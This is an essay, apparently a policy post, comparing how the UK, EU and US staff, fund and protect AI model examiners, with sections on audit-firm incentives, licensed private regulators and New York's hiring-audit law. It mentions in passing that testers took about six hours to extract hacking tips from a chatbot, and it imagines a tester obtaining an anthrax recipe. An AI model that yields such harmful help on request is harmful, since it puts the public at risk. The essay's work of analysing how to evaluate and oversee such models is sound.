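The British government's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. HM Treasury promised it another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that the institute's testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they examined. It took them about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute can't order developers to fix any problems it finds.

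Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The 36 people work in the office's evaluation unit. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* (Pisonero Hernández) gives a slightly higher official figure of over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimates in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* that the job will probably take more than 150 people.

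The European Commission is hiring slowly. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 enforcement posts for 2027, subject to budget. Some are for lawyers and paralegals, and the first contract lasts one year. The office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts.

The American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen. CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, a third of it from a temporary loan.

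IFP, a think tank that wants CAISI to grow, estimates its costs by allowing about $350,000 a year for each employee, adding 10% for other overheads, then adding 18% for computing and outside contracts. That comes to about $454,000 per person, so $15 million would pay for 33 people, and the $84 million that IFP recommends would pay for about 185. The White House has requested $27 million for 2027. A House bill offers $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

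| | Staff | Pay | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | Up to £145,000, except for senior leaders | None |
| EU AI Office | More than 140, of whom about 40 work on AI safety | $55,000–120,000 in earlier job postings, with little tax | Can demand documents and access, and impose fines |
| CAISI | Probably a few dozen | About $195,000 at the top of the ordinary federal scale, with exceptions for senior experts | None, tests by agreement |

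The EU salaries come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Many of the British staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Someone offered $2 million a year would give up nine-tenths of it to work at CAISI for $195,000. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, hopes experts will come for "tours of duty". Temporary posts may be the only realistic way to hire them, but an examiner who expects to return to the industry in two years has a reason not to offend a future employer. A long ban on returning would remove that reason, but it would probably also deter many applicants.

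### How many people the work needs

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine audit regimes in high-risk industries. Their first, rough approximation is that the public auditor of advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees, as in nuclear safety.

The price of private audits gives another rough estimate. If an audit at the second of the four AI Assurance Levels costs $1 million and an auditor costs $350,000 a year, each audit takes just under three person-years. Annual audits of the six companies in the White House Accord would then require about 17 people. If deeper, continuous audits cost $5 million a year per company, they would require about 86 people. Even several hundred people would be far fewer than the number of bank examiners in America, and AI tools could help them do more.

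A government needs a few hundred people to examine the frontier developers, so it doesn't have to train a whole new profession first. Some of them must be able to tell when a training record is misleading, and the developers want to hire the same people. Examining the EU's high-risk uses would take many more people because far more companies build those systems. This is one practical reason for letting most of those companies assess themselves.

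### Who can dismiss the examiner

Governments could employ the experts directly, let developers hire audit firms that an oversight body supervises, or license private regulators whose services developers must buy. Insurers could also require an examination before covering a developer. These arrangements differ in who can influence the examiner and how.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the examiner | Who can dismiss the examiner |
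|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency | Taxpayers, or developers through a fee | The government | The government |
| Audit firm with an overseer | The developer | The developer | The developer, and the overseer can disqualify the firm |
| Licensed private regulator | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer by switching, or the government by revoking the licence |
| Verification for insurance | The developer, directly or through its premium | The developer or the insurer, depending on the policy | Whichever of them hired the examiner |

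Politicians can fire a public agency's staff, though a developer that dislikes the agency's findings can't. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. Burns's successor left after three months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, raised reports of this in *CAISI Letter*, addressed to two White House officials.

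By November CAISI still had no permanent head, and its officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and money. Before that, its tests seem to have had little effect on the decision in June to block Anthropic's most advanced models, Transformer reports.

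Obernolte's bill would write CAISI into law, which would make it harder to abolish. Giving its director a fixed term and requiring it to publish would do more to protect its findings.

Burns's removal also shows how hard it is to avoid conflicts of interest in such a small field. A government that rejects everyone who has worked for a developer loses many of the people who know how frontier models are made. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment research at OpenAI. Britain handled a similar conflict without losing the person. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the AI Security Institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining.

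Stein and colleagues would reserve public examiners for work where mistakes matter most, including tests that need access to a model's internals. Private firms could do most governance and security audits, and black-box tests, under public oversight. They reason that governments tend to examine an industry directly when its risks are severe and uncertain, its information is sensitive and its claims are expensive to verify. But they describe how governments divide the work in nine cases without measuring how well each division performs. They cite aviation as an industry with heavy public involvement, yet the FAA still lost track of MCAS.

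### An auditor for the auditors

Dean Ball's model for private audits is American accounting, where a private non-profit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the non-profit, according to Hyperdimensional. Ball puts the average audit fee below 0.10% of a company's revenue, but he got that figure from OpenAI's Codex and checked it only casually.

Under the Illinois law and the White House Accord, the developer also hires its own auditor. An overseer is supposed to ensure that a dishonest report hurts the auditor more than losing the client. National accreditation bodies already oversee Europe's notified bodies, and a European network reviews the accreditation bodies, according to *AI-Sicherheitszertifizierung*, a German guide to AI certification.

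The best evidence on who should choose the auditor comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, cited by Stein and colleagues). Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

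The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of who chooses the auditor. A pollution reading is also much easier to repeat than a judgment about an AI company's safeguards. But the experiment is still a strong argument for having developers pay into a fund that an overseer uses to appoint auditors. Stein and colleagues similarly suggest a pool of auditors appointed according to their expertise.

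A small market would still make auditors hard to discipline. If only three firms can audit a frontier developer, an overseer that suspends one may leave a developer without a suitable auditor. And an audit firm with three clients loses perhaps a third of its income when one leaves.

The American AI industry may end up overseeing itself. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for an independent, industry-led body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the head of the president's AI task force, may let the leading companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. FINRA answers to a federal regulator with its own staff and powers. Without such a supervisor, an AI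 body would let developers both pay their auditors and control the people who discipline them.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from the same shortage of expertise in government. They propose that the government decide what outcome it wants, such as a low rate of accidents in self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every company in the industry would have to hire one. The regulators would write detailed rules, monitor their clients, penalise violations and compete to invent better methods. A bank's regulator, for example, might build AI tools that sample transactions automatically.

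Such a regulator could work in many countries, with a licence from each. It would also have more reason than a government office to invest in new technology. When Hadfield and Clark wrote the paper, Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI and Clark worked for Anthropic, both companies that such regulators might examine.

Developers would prefer a lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent leniency by setting rules for the private regulators and judging them by results. That should work when harm is frequent enough to count. If self-driving cars overseen by one regulator crash twice as often as those overseen by another, officials will see it within months.

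Judging licensed regulators by their records would work badly for catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 5% chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record (0.99^5), and the lax one still has a 77% chance (0.95^5). The government would probably see two clean records and renew both licences. To tell the two apart, officials would have to examine the regulators' methods, and they would need their own experts to do that. Licensed regulators could reduce the number of experts a government needs, but it would still need some very good ones.

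Ball builds on Hadfield's work, but the private bodies in Ball's plan would only check developers against their own promises, and federal agencies would supervise them. Ball thinks governments are too bad at recruiting experts and buying technology to do the checking themselves, and that the private bodies would also have to use AI extensively. The plan would need no new law if insurers refused to cover a developer's liability until the developer passed the check.

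An insurer has a better motive than the developer to hire a strict examiner, because the insurer pays when something goes wrong. The motive is weaker for the largest disasters, since an insurer's losses stop at the limit of the policy or at its own bankruptcy. Ball also lists ways the whole scheme could fail: the cost could keep new companies out, the verifiers could become too friendly with the industry or lobby alongside it, and the checks could become mere paperwork.

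The draft Great American AI Act, which its sponsors have not introduced in Congress, would have CAISI license and oversee independent verification organisations. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed organisation to audit them but could ignore its recommendations. CAISI would need far more than its current few dozen staff to judge these organisations well.

### What happened to New York's hiring audits

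Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen applicants with hiring software to have it independently audited for race and sex bias every year and to publish a summary. The main measurement compares the rates at which the software advances different groups. If it advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Anyone with the data and a spreadsheet can calculate this ratio, so the law hardly depends on scarce experts.

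Few employers published anything, however. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18, or under 5%, and the required notices to applicants from 13. The law covers only software that largely replaces or substantially assists a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its software does, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results didn't publish them.

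In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department that enforces the law. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that software rejected them.

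Frontier AI laws can avoid the first of these problems more easily. There are only a few frontier developers, all well-known, and Illinois uses computing power and revenue to identify which ones need an audit. Local Law 144 also provides no evidence about whether an expert with deep access can find a hidden danger in a model, because its auditors never attempt anything that difficult.

New York's failure to enforce its law is more relevant. The law required an independent auditor, but the city rarely checked whether an employer had hired one. An AI regulator that waits for complaints would probably learn even less, since the public can't see a company's internal models. The Comptroller's auditors found the problem by repeating part of the department's work, and an overseer of AI auditors would likewise have to repeat part of theirs.

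### Experts from one circle

Critics of the AI safety movement say that many evaluators come from one circle of people who worry about AI causing a catastrophe and often have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The critics expect these evaluators to find the dangers they already believe in. This political objection applies however governments arrange the examinations.

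Evaluators move among the same few employers. The EU safety unit's early hires included people from Google and the British institute, and several of the institute's leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These moves show that the labour market is small, though people who have shared an employer can still disagree. METR's reviewers, who might be expected to raise the alarm, agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models was low.

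An evaluator's outlook also matters less when other people can repeat the test. If a tester gets a recipe for anthrax out of a chatbot, a sceptic with the right clearance can try the same prompts. When results depend more on judgment, a sceptic could help design the test and agree with the evaluators beforehand on what would count as a dangerous result.

The objection is stronger when it concerns what evaluators choose to examine. The British institute concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, has urged the Commission not to spend all its resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice fears that the American focus on national security will overshadow privacy and civil rights. If five evaluators share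 assumptions about what could go wrong, they may all miss the same problem, much as several AI reviewers can miss the same bug. Hiring more accountants, product testers and security specialists would help, and those professions are much larger.

### Access by permission

Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models with reduced safeguards. It did this work under voluntary agreements. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI and Anthropic can limit private evaluators' access and stop using them. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report therefore risks losing access or future work.

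Even the British institute has incomplete information. It describes its access to companies' development methods as privileged, but The Star reports that its researchers aren't told how the top models are trained.

METR criticised Anthropic's risk report and still got deeper access for its next review, which supports the case for voluntary access, although the two may have agreed on that access earlier. A company that has publicly praised an evaluator would also be embarrassed to shut that evaluator out. But embarrassment matters most to companies that care about a reputation for safety, and those are probably not the ones that most need examining.

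A legal right of access solves this problem, and the EU has begun to use its own. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned developers' security and independent outside evaluations of their models. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself. It would then have to decide what to ask for and notice what was missing. Its safety unit has about 40 people to cover every frontier developer that sells in Europe.
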